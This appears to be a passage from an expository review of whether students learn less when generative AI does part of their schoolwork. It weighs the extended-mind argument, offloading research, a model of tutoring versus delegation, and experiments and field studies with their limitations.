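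Students can also hand over only the simpler steps to AI. Rummel, Nachtigall and Panadero (2026), in *With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook*, compare AI to a kitchen machine that can guide its owner through a recipe step by step. Someone who can't cook gets dinner but may never learn to cook, while an experienced cook uses the machine for chopping and tries more ambitious dishes. Similarly, a student could use AI for grammar and phrasing and spend the time she saves reading the literature and revising her draft.

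Rummel and colleagues see two problems with this. The student may never learn to write a grammatical text from scratch, and she needs some prior knowledge to do anything useful with what the AI gives her. They cite a 2025 study by Radtke and Rummel in which novice writers often revised AI-produced texts only superficially and put less effort into it than into revising their own drafts. Students with more experience of academic writing revised more thoroughly. Experienced writers may also differ in motivation or general ability, so knowledge may not explain the difference. Still, the findings suggest that beginners don't reliably spend the time AI saves them on harder thinking.

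It therefore seems that students can attempt higher-level work before they have mastered the basics. They can work on concepts before procedures, and can practice evaluating an argument soon after they first read it. But they still need relevant knowledge when they judge something. They can acquire that knowledge late, or partly through the judging, but in each of the successful cases the students did a substantial part of the thinking and someone taught them what they were missing.

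### Whether a tool can count as part of the knower

All of this assumes that the student has to be the one who knows things. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that the mind can extend beyond the head. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that Otto therefore believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

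The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim from another in the same paper, about processing. If a person always has a calculator clipped to her and consistently uses it, the calculator may be part of the system she thinks with. An AI may qualify under both claims, since it supplies information as the notebook does and works things out as the calculator does.

The same reasoning could answer the worry about students. On this view, a student who always has an AI at hand knows when to use a paired t-test in the way that Otto knows the address in his notebook, and testing her without the AI is as unfair as testing him without the notebook. This goes further than the view that schools should judge people together with their tools, because it implies that the tool's knowledge is the student's own.

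Clark and Chalmers didn't think that any handy source of information qualifies, however. Otto's notebook meets four conditions:

- Otto rarely acts on a matter without consulting the notebook if it contains something relevant.
- The information is readily available to him.
- When he looks something up, he automatically accepts it.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

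They considered the last condition debatable, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

AI does fairly well on access, since a student with a phone can reach it almost anywhere outside an exam room. But while Otto finds the same words each time he opens his notebook, she may not get the same answer twice, because the answer depends on how she words her question and the company behind the AI can replace the model.

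AI does worst on the condition that the person accepted the information in the past. Otto once knew the address and judged it worth recording. The student's AI gives her a new analysis of a new file, and she has never considered that analysis, let alone accepted it. If past acceptance is required, very little of what an AI can generate is already part of what she knows. Without that requirement, it is hard to explain why she doesn't also believe everything in every library she could search from her phone.

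The condition about trust causes a different problem. A student who automatically accepts whatever the AI tells her meets the condition, but she isn't checking anything, and when the AI is wrong she is over-relying on it. If she examines each answer before accepting it, she is checking, but she is treating the AI as a source to assess, much as she would treat a classmate, and she needs something other than the AI to assess it with.

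A defender can answer that people sometimes doubt their own memories too. Inga might think the museum is on 53rd Street, feel unsure, and remember walking there from a particular subway station. Her memory is still part of her mind, even though she used one part of it to check another. A student could likewise use a second AI to check the first. This shows that the trust condition can't require blind acceptance every time. But Inga had a reason to feel unsure, and she could tell which of her memories was more reliable. A student whose two AIs give different answers about an omitted variable has to decide between them, and if both make the same mistake, she gets no warning.

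Even if we fully accept the theory of the extended mind, the student's report would still contain the mistakes. If the AI is part of her mind, its false claim that tutoring "raises" exam scores becomes her own false belief.

How much of the reply holds depends on the type of knowledge. A reliable tool is often as good as memory for a formula, a date or the command that runs a t-test. Schoonover's seventh-grader could check the figures on Tubman against his notes without having memorized any of them. But he had to notice that they were worth checking, and the tumor experiment shows how easily people overlook an idea they read only moments earlier. AI can help with this too, since it often points out problems nobody asked about. When it doesn't, the student herself needs to know enough of the subject's concepts to suspect that something is missing and to understand the explanation she asks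 for.

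## How doing the work builds knowledge, and what changes when AI does part of it

Students learn much of a subject by doing its assignments. Suppose a beginning programmer has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. She has to recall how a loop works, write one that keeps track of the largest number so far, and understand why it gives the right answer. If she sets the "largest so far" to 0 at the start, her function will work on most lists but return 0 for a list of negative numbers, and she has to find out why. An AI can do any or all of these steps for her.

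### Recalling

Retrieval practice strengthens memory, but the benefit may not show at once. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 undergraduates four periods to learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters. In each period, students either read the passage or wrote down everything they could remember, and nobody told them what they had missed. Half of each group took a final test after five minutes and the other half after a week.

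| What students did in the four periods | Times they read the passage | Confidence that they would remember it in a week (1–7) | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read were the most confident, but they remembered the least after a week. Similarly, a programming student who asks an AI for the loop syntax every time gets it right but never practices recalling it, and she may not notice that she can't write it from memory.

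An AI tutor can also get students to recall more by writing quiz questions. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (An, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with about 60 students in two data science courses. One week, students answered AI-written multiple-choice questions every 10 to 15 minutes during lectures, and they averaged 89% on a quiz the week after. They averaged 73% on the quiz for a later week without such questions. The two weeks covered different material, so part of the gap may come from an easier topic or an easier quiz. The instructor had to check the questions before using them.

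Students probably remember more from a test when they write the answers than when the test is multiple choice. McDaniel, Roediger and McDermott note in *Generalizing test-enhanced learning from the laboratory to the classroom* that experiments, mostly with word lists, have generally found that a test helps memory more when people have to produce the answer than when they only recognize it. A chatbot can ask for a written answer and respond to it, which used to take a teacher. But it may misjudge how hard its questions are. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites evidence that students sometimes score lower on AI-written questions even when experts have reviewed the questions favorably.

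### Producing an answer

People also remember material better if they produced some of it themselves. In the classic experiment, some people read the word pair "winter – snow", while others saw "winter – s _ _ _" and filled in the missing letters. *The generation effect* (2007), a review of 86 studies, reports an average benefit of 0.40 SD.

*Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) compares students who, for example, filled in missing letters or put scrambled sentences in order with students who read the intact text. The first group learned more, with a benefit of 0.41 SD for whole texts, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to ahead of about 66% of it. Longer study time did not explain the benefit.

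The students were reconstructing an existing text, which is quite different from writing an essay. But Schindler and Richter also found signs that the benefit is largest when the task calls for thinking that the text doesn't already prompt. Readers of an explanatory text tend to take in one fact at a time, so putting its sentences in order makes them work out how the facts connect. If this carries over to essays, a history student would learn nearly as much history if an AI fixed her spelling, but much less if it organized her argument. An AI tutor could instead leave that thinking to the student by giving her the main points out of order, or by giving the programming student a function with the crucial line missing.

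### Explaining a step and repairing a mistake

Self-explanation means working out for oneself why a step is right. If the programming student asks an AI why its function starts from the first number in the list rather than 0, she gets a clear explanation at once but doesn't find out whether she could have given it herself. A tutor can ask her for the explanation first and then comment on it.

The evidence for this kind of tutoring is modest so far. In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) assigned 92 people to three groups that each practiced calculus for an hour. One group didn't explain their steps, another chose explanations from a menu, and the third wrote explanations and got AI feedback on them. All three groups improved, and their final test scores did not differ significantly. The people who wrote explanations later gave better ones on one type of new problem,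 but the evidence for other types was weaker. Writing explanations leaves less time for solving problems, so it is mildly encouraging that their scores didn't clearly suffer.

Mistakes are useful because they show a student that she has misunderstood something. Suppose her function for finding the largest number in a list returns 0 when all the numbers are negative. By tracing the code by hand, she can see that her starting value of 0 is larger than everything in the list, so it never gets replaced. What she learns about starting values will also help her write a function that finds the smallest number. If she instead pastes her code into a chatbot and gets back a corrected version, the function works, but she may make the same mistake next week.

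An AI tutor could show her a list on which her function fails and let her find the cause. It could also explain the mistake. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) tested such explanations in seven online lessons for people training as tutors. Everyone got ordinary corrective feedback, and some could also request an AI explanation. The paper reports significant benefits in two lessons, of 0.28 and 0.33 SD. Stronger learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but such adjustments can miss unmeasured differences.

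### When offloading does harm

Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define cognitive offloading in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) as physical action that reduces the mental effort of a task by changing what it requires a person to process. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder.

Offloading often improves performance but weakens memory for the offloaded material. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had students copy arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. Students could memorize several pictures at once or keep looking back. When looking back meant a two-second wait, they looked back less and performed worse on the copying task, but did better on a surprise memory test.

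In a second experiment, students knew that a memory test was coming, and offloading still hurt their memory. In a third, the researchers forced some students to offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test recovered almost all of the loss. So a student who relies on a tool can still learn if she means to. But these students had to look at every picture and move it themselves. Someone who pastes in an AI's analysis may never look at its parts, and then intending to learn does little to help.

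Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. The distinction depends on what the student is there to learn. A biology student can have AI format her bibliography without missing practice she needs for biology, but a student in a library research course could miss practice the course is meant to provide. Riva and colleagues also discuss "never-skilling", which means failing to acquire basic skills during training. For first-year students, this is a greater danger than losing skills they already have.

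Students may offload to AI even the parts of their work that would be useful practice. *Get the unbalance right* describes experiments on reminders in which people tended to offload more than they needed to, and even more if they had been allowed to offload earlier.

### An AI's answer as a worked example

A student can also learn from an AI's answer, as she can from a worked example in a textbook. Textbooks include these fully solved problems because a beginner can use up most of her working memory searching for the first step of an unfamiliar problem. With the solution in front of her, she can concentrate on why each step follows from the last.

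The programming student can use an AI's function in this way. She might run it on a list of negative numbers, ask why it starts where it does, then close the chat and write a function for the smallest number. She then does some recalling, producing and explaining, though later than if she had started alone. If she copies the function and submits it within a minute, she does none of this.

AI answers are harder to learn from than textbook examples. A textbook's author chooses examples that prepare students for other problems, which the teacher then assigns. When AI solves the assigned problem, the student has nothing left to practice on unless she finds or invents another one. Someone has also usually checked the textbook's solution. A student who can easily follow a well-written solution may think she could produce it, much as the students who kept rereading about sea otters overestimated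 how much they would remember.

### A model of tutoring and delegation

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, present a formal model of how AI can both help and harm learning. They use the model to interpret their own experiment, so the results are not independent evidence for it. In the experiment, access to AI raised students' scores on later unaided tests, but the gain faded for those who had AI write for them.

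In the model, a student divides her effort between research (reading and searching) and writing an essay. Both add to her knowledge. Her essay gets better the more effort she puts into writing it and the more she knows. She cares about both the essay and her knowledge. Each extra unit of effort is harder for her than the one before.

AI can tutor a student, so that she learns more from the same amount of research. It can also write the essay for her, which Contractor and Reyes call delegation. A student who delegates writes less, and their model implies that she also reads less. A student who writes her own essay reads both because she wants to know the subject and because knowing it improves her essay. If the AI writes the essay, only the first reason is left.

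As an illustration, suppose knowledge equals *t* times research effort plus writing effort, where *t* is 1 without a tutor and 1.5 with one. The values of *t* and the effort levels are invented.

| Use of AI | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 × 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Tutoring only | 4 | 3 | 1.5 × 4 + 3 = 9 |
| Delegation only | 2 | 0 | 1 × 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.5 + 0 = 3.75 |

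Tutoring alone adds 3 units to a student's knowledge. Half of the gain comes from learning more per unit of research, and half from the extra unit of research she does because research is now more productive. Delegation alone reduces her knowledge by 4 units. If she uses AI for both, she gains only 1.75 units from the tutor instead of 3, because she does less of the research that the tutor makes more productive. She ends up with less knowledge than if she had never used AI, even though the tutor works equally well for her.

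In the full model, the effort levels follow from what the student wants. In slightly simplified notation, let *r* be research effort and *w* writing effort. Her knowledge is *K* = (*a* + *τ*)*r* + *bw*, where *a* and *b* are what she learns from a unit of each kind of effort and *τ* is the tutor's contribution. The quality of her own essay is *w* + *φK*, where *φ* is how much her knowledge shows in it. She values a unit of knowledge at *k* and a unit of essay quality at *q*, and effort costs her (*r*² + *w*²)/2*μ*, so a higher *μ* means that effort is easier. She does best by adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

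- If she writes the essay, *r* = *μ*(*k* + *φq*)(*a* + *τ*) and *w* = *μ*[(*k* + *φq*)*b* + *q*].
- If the AI writes it, *r* = *μk*(*a* + *τ*) and *w* = *μkb*.

When she delegates, every term with *q*, the reward for a good essay, disappears from the formulas for both kinds of effort. Her writing effort stays above zero, unlike in the table of invented numbers, because she still learns something by taking notes or organizing her ideas.

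Contractor and Reyes graph their model with *a*, *b*, *k*, *q*, *φ* and *μ* all equal to 1. With those values, and if *τ* is 0.5, a student's knowledge is 5 without AI, 7.5 with tutoring only, 2 with delegation only and 3.25 with both. For a student who delegates to get back to 5, *τ* would have to be 1, so the tutor would have to double what she learns from each unit of research.

A student delegates an essay to AI if the AI's essay, plus the time and effort she saves, is worth more to her than the reward for her own essay plus the knowledge she would gain by writing it. She may even hand in a worse essay than she would have written, because it spares her the work. Students who value knowledge highly are less likely to delegate, and they also work harder in general. A simple comparison of students who delegate with students who don't will therefore make delegation look more harmful than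 it is.

The model leaves out some of what students do with AI. Students in the model delegate either all of the work or none of it, so they never revise an AI's draft, and the AI's essay adds nothing to their knowledge by itself. A student who studied the essay as a worked example would be doing something closer to research with a tutor.

### What programming students remembered

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) measured how much students remember of work they did with AI. They gave computer science students at the University of New South Wales up to 30 minutes for three introductory C programming tasks. Nearly all the students had a year or less of experience with C. The researchers randomly assigned students to use either ChatGPT or Google with its AI features turned off. The analysis covers 55 students.

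The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code, against 69% for the others. Everyone then answered ten open-ended questions without seeing their code, some about general programming concepts and some about details of their own solutions. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%. On the same questions 48 hours later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Right after the session, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others.

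The two groups forgot at a similar rate, which suggests that the ChatGPT users learned less during the task. If they had learned as much and then forgotten it faster, the groups would have had similar scores on the first quiz. But 55 students are too few to reveal a small difference in forgetting, and the first quiz may have slowed forgetting in both groups by giving them practice in recalling the material.

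It is less clear why the ChatGPT users remembered less. They spent an average of 16.4 minutes on the task, compared with 24.1 for the others, so the cause may be less time with the material, less thought about it, or both. Both groups rated the first task as about equally demanding, but the ChatGPT users' mental effort rose less as the tasks got harder.

The averages also combine two ways of working. Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues did not compare how much the two groups remembered. One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking for hints instead of solutions, but the conversation became repetitive and the student ran out of time on the second task.

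A student who can't recall a line of her code may still be able to write a similar program, and the experiment didn't test that. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. Those given an AI code generator did better at writing code while they had it. On tests without it, right afterwards and a week later, they did not differ significantly from those who had practiced without AI.

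How much students learn probably depends on how much of the work the AI does. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students produced code with either a chatbot or a coding agent, which can write and edit a program's files itself. Afterwards, the students who had used the agent to build a website did substantially worse on questions about what their code contained and what it was for.

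## What students can do when the AI is taken away

Step 3 of the argument is that students who let AI do the thinking end up knowing less than they would have without it. Several teams have tested this. In some studies the students with AI did worse afterwards, and in others they did better.

### Losses within a single session

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 math students at a high school in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, one group practiced with GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. A second group used GPT Tutor, which was built with input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. All the students then took an exam without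 AI in the same 90-minute session.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor, which gave hints, solved 127% more. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group, so the hints avoided the loss, but the students' greater success in practice did not raise their exam scores.

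Contractor and Reyes convert the 17% drop to 0.19 SD, which is about 5 points out of 100. The drop sounds larger as a percentage because the exam was hard and the control group averaged only about 31, judging from these figures.

Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the answer was correct only 51% of the time, so some students copied faulty solutions as well as missing practice. GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers, may have given more accurate help. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference between the chatbots' effects came from GPT Tutor withholding answers. A current AI system would get nearly all high school problems right, so students would copy fewer faulty solutions but have even less reason to work anything out.

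The sessions covered about 15% of the math curriculum, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. But each exam came right after practice, so it didn't measure what students remembered later.

A low score right after losing the AI can also reflect less effort. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Two used fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the third used practice reading questions for the SAT, a college admissions test. Some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, it already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip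 any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the loss. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve that many without knowing fractions. The researchers kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the control group, so more people who were weak at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a pretest that everyone took without AI. The loss shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 SD, and the difference in how often the groups skipped problems could easily have been due to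 chance.

In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints or clarification. The 12% who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%. The groups had scored about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it may have been the most determined.

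Ten minutes is probably too short for these adults to have forgotten how to subtract fractions. They had missed some practice, and seeing how quickly the AI could solve a problem may have made them less willing to work through one themselves. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted until the next day. Because their pay was flat, they also had little reason to keep trying, whereas a student in an exam has a grade at stake.

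### Losses over months of schoolwork

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied AI use over a much longer period, using up to 30 months of records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. Schools there give monthly closed-book exams in every subject, and students do their weekly homework on a digital platform that records scores and completion times. In a June 2025 survey, students reported when they had started using generative AI. About 80% had started by then.

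The students chose whether to use AI, so the researchers compared how scores changed over time for those who used it and those who didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the average score of students who start using AI in March falls from 100 to 82 by September, while the average for students who never use it rises from 100 to 101. The estimated effect is −18 − 1 = −19 points.

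Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were an estimated 18% higher than they would otherwise have been. The time they took per assignment had fallen from 64 to about 45 minutes. Their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. The drop was about 27% in social science subjects, 22% in math and 9% in Chinese.

Scores fell more slowly on the high school and college entrance exams, which cover several years of material. Among all AI users, scores fell by an average of 7% on each exam. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, they fell by 24% on the high school exam and 18% on the college exam.

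The time students spent on homework may explain this. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Of the students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished faster than that, and these faster students scored high on homework but very low on exams. Strömberg and colleagues call this "homework outsourcing". AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes scored higher on homework than non-users who took as long, and about the same on exams. These AI users had been average students before they started using AI, so their earlier ability doesn't explain why they kept up on exams.

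This suggests that AI didn't reduce how much students learned from an hour of homework, and that most students did badly because they put in less time. But Strömberg and colleagues warn against treating the link with homework time as causal. A student whose parents supervise her homework may take longer and also learn more in other ways.

The third of students with the highest earlier scores lost 24%, compared with 16% for the lowest third. The loss also rose with AI use, from 5% among students who reported up to an hour a week to 30% among those who reported at least five hours.

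### How far to trust the Chinese estimates

Difference-in-differences works only if, without AI, users' scores would have moved in parallel with non-users' scores (the parallel-trends assumption). The evidence for this from before students started using AI is very good. For ten months, the two groups had nearly identical exam scores, homework scores and homework times, and their family backgrounds were similar.

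But even if students had similar scores in the past, something else could have changed when some of them started using AI. For example, a boy who gets his own smartphone may install a chatbot and several games in the same week. Strömberg and colleagues answer that big drops almost never happened without AI, since only five students who weren't using it lost more than 20% over six months. Phones, illness or boredom are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole loss, though they could explain some of it.

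The starting dates are another weakness, because students reported them from memory, in some cases more than two years later. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for each AI tool, but nobody checked whether they did. If many students had given dates that were too late, their exam scores would have started falling before those dates, and they didn't. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly than it did. A student might also remember when his grades slipped and assume that he started using AI around then, which would make AI look responsible for an earlier problem. The platform's records partly support the reported dates, since homework times also fell after them.

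The earliest start dates students reported are hard to believe. Strömberg and colleagues estimate a loss of around 25% in early 2023 for students who said they had started using AI five months before, and the study follows one group that reported starting in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and students in mainland China needed a VPN to reach it. Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the survey, came out in August 2023. Students who really used generative AI in the fall of 2022 must have had something much weaker, which probably couldn't do a teenager's homework in nine subjects. If they misremembered, something other than AI lowered their scores that winter.

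Few students reported starting so early, so this hardly affects the 20% loss on monthly exams. It matters much more for the losses of 18% and 24% on the entrance exams, which are based entirely on students who said they had started by June 2023.

The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. A 20% fall in the average across all subjects is 1.4 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to below about 92% of it. Part of this is an artifact of averaging, because a student's strong and weak subjects partly cancel out. Averages therefore vary less between students than scores in one subject do, and the same fall equals more SDs. In math alone, the loss was 0.84 SD, still more than four times the loss in the Turkish experiment. Strömberg and colleagues nevertheless call the two results similar because both losses are about a fifth of the average score.

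The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small reduction in homework. AI saved these students 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5–6% of their total study time, and they still spent 35 hours a week in class. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students also outsourced other schoolwork, and that they got less out of lessons because they hadn't practiced the earlier material. Both explanations are plausible, but the records don't show either directly.

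The estimates imply that by June 2025 AI had lowered the whole county's average exam score by 9.9%, a drop that one might also expect schools to have noticed. Strömberg and colleagues reply that a teacher usually sees a student's scores in only one subject, where they quite often fall this much for other reasons.

AI users lost about 23% on exams that were identical across the county, so differences in exam difficulty between schools don't explain the result. AI therefore probably lowered these students' unaided performance. The size of the loss is much less certain, and the estimate comes from a single county.

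### A randomized trial over a semester

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues at the University of Maryland, reports a trial from the fall of 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers randomly gave some instructors' classes an AI tutor built on GPT-4o, so students did not choose for themselves whether to have access. The tutor drew on materials the instructor had selected, and the instructor could set it either to answer questions directly or to tutor.

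Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in classes with the tutor than in other sections of the same course, and 0.29 SD lower when compared across all courses. Students with the tutor also participated 0.90 SD less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Their homework scores didn't improve. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for others.

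These estimates are less precise than they would be if the researchers had randomized the 2,379 students individually. They randomized the 30 instructors instead, so if a few strict graders happened to get the tutor, all of their students' grades would lower the tutor group's average. The loss across all courses is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone could produce a difference that large up to one time in ten. The 0.37 SD estimate comes from only part of the sample.

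A course grade is also a poor measure of what students can do without AI. It may include homework they did with AI, and where participation counts, students who skip online discussions lose points even if they learn just as much. Students without the course tutor could presumably still use ChatGPT, so the trial tests only the effect of adding one more AI tool.

Adding a tutor to a course doesn't guarantee that students will use it to practice. In the trial, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

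### Gains when everyone studies for the same time

Contractor and Reyes found that AI helped. In the spring of 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont spent up to 35 minutes in a computer lab learning about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. They also wrote an essay of about 500 words on the topic. The researchers randomly assigned half of the rooms to allow AI and gave the students there a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o, which about two-thirds of them used. Everyone took a short test without AI right after. About a week later, they were given a second test and essay they hadn't been told to expect, again without AI.

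| Outcome | Average without AI | Gain from access to AI | Gain in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test right afterwards | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 |
| First essay, AI allowed | 5.5 out of 10 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Second essay, no AI | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The later results are the ones that matter for learning, and they are uncertain. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as those observed about 7% of the time on the second test (p = 0.068) and about 8% of the time on the second essay (p = 0.083). Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%. Still, the gaps on the test and the essay were in the same direction, and the graders didn't know which students had used AI.

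Cheating explains part of the gain on the first test. Students who had been allowed AI while studying were more likely to keep using forbidden resources during the test. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who later admitted to this, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. When they instead left out the students a proctor had caught, it was 0.24 SD. No one was caught cheating, or admitted to cheating, on the test a week later.

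Both groups studied for about 33 minutes, but students with AI spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more. They scored better than the other students but didn't rate their own knowledge any higher than the others rated theirs.

Students without AI thought, on average, that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, over six times the actual effect of 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed AI estimated the gain at 3.0 points.

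Two other experiments with university students also found gains. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 students prepare for an exam and paid them for good answers. All had textbook excerpts, and some also had an AI tutor based on GPT-4. The tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 SD on average. Students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes, which is some evidence against the idea that students should always try on their own first.

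Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, tested a specially designed AI tutor with 194 physics students. According to Strömberg and colleagues, the students learned more in less time with the tutor than in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. The experiment is good evidence that a well-designed AI lesson can teach. It is weaker evidence about step 3, because it compared the tutor with a class, not with the same assignment done without help.

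### Students who had AI write for them

At Middlebury, students could use AI however they liked. A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the users into three groups: those who worked with AI, mostly by asking it to explain things; those who had it do the work for them; and those who did both. The table shows how far ahead each group was of the students without AI, in standard deviations.

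| How students used AI | Students | First test | Second test | First essay, AI allowed | Second essay, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it | 46 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Did both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Had it do the work | 7 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best essays. A week later, without AI, they wrote slightly worse essays than students who had never had it. We would expect this if AI raised the level of students' work without developing their knowledge.

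But there were only seven students, so one or two unusual ones could change these averages a great deal, and neither negative result is distinguishable from zero. The drop from the first essay to the second is still statistically significant (p = 0.023), but it mostly shows that GPT-4o wrote better essays than the students did.

The sorting is uncertain as well. When Contractor and Reyes had an AI model label the same conversations, it put 18 students in this group instead of seven. The seven also scored higher on the test before the session, getting 43% of the questions right, compared with 27% for the students who worked with AI. They may have delegated the essay because they already knew something about the topic and cared less about learning more.

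Twenty students had AI write some of their text and also worked with the AI, and they did at least as well on the later test as those who only worked with it. With so few students this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some delegation does little harm if the student also asks for explanations.

### The average of 14 other experiments

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments that randomly gave some students AI and then tested everyone without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to ahead of about 58% of it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.08 to 0.29 SD.

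This is the best single number available on whether access to AI helps or harms students in experiments, and it is positive. However, it averages over very different ways of using AI. The estimates range from a loss of 0.19 SD, for the Turkish students with GPT Base, to a gain of 0.86 SD, in an experiment where Hou and colleagues gave engineering students a structured way to prompt the AI. Few students get that kind of guidance when they do homework.

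The selection also leaves out most of the losses described above. Strömberg and colleagues didn't randomize; Liu, Christian and colleagues didn't study students; and the Maryland trial is also not among the 14. These exclusions are mostly reasonable, but they mean the average comes largely from short or supervised use. Four of the 14 are fairly small studies of medical or dental students, and three of those found gains of 0.40 to 0.67 SD. Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

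In one of the 14 studies, Bassner and colleagues gave beginning programmers in Munich a 90-minute exercise with ChatGPT, a more restrictive AI tutor or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but the study found no effect on learning.

### Why the results differ

| Study | AI | Time spent studying | Test | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4, giving answers or hints | One class session | Same session | −0.19 SD (answers), −0.01 SD (hints) |
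| Liu, Christian and colleagues | GPT-5, giving answers | As long as the problems took | Same session | −0.20 to −0.45 SD |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Chatbots that students chose | Up to the student | 6–10 months after starting | −0.84 SD in math |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | GPT-4o tutor for the course | Up to the student | Course grade, perhaps partly aided | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |
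| Contractor and Reyes | GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | At once and a week later | 0.28 and 0.21 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues | GPT-4 tutor for the textbook | One study session | Exam after studying | 0.23 SD |

Study time explains much of the difference between the two results. At Middlebury, students had little else to do in the lab, so those who got help from AI used the minutes they saved to read more. The Chinese teenagers could stop as soon as they finished their homework. Those who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users showed no clear loss, which fits the Middlebury result. Contractor and Reyes warn that their Middlebury result doesn't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning, because students at home may spend the saved time on something else.

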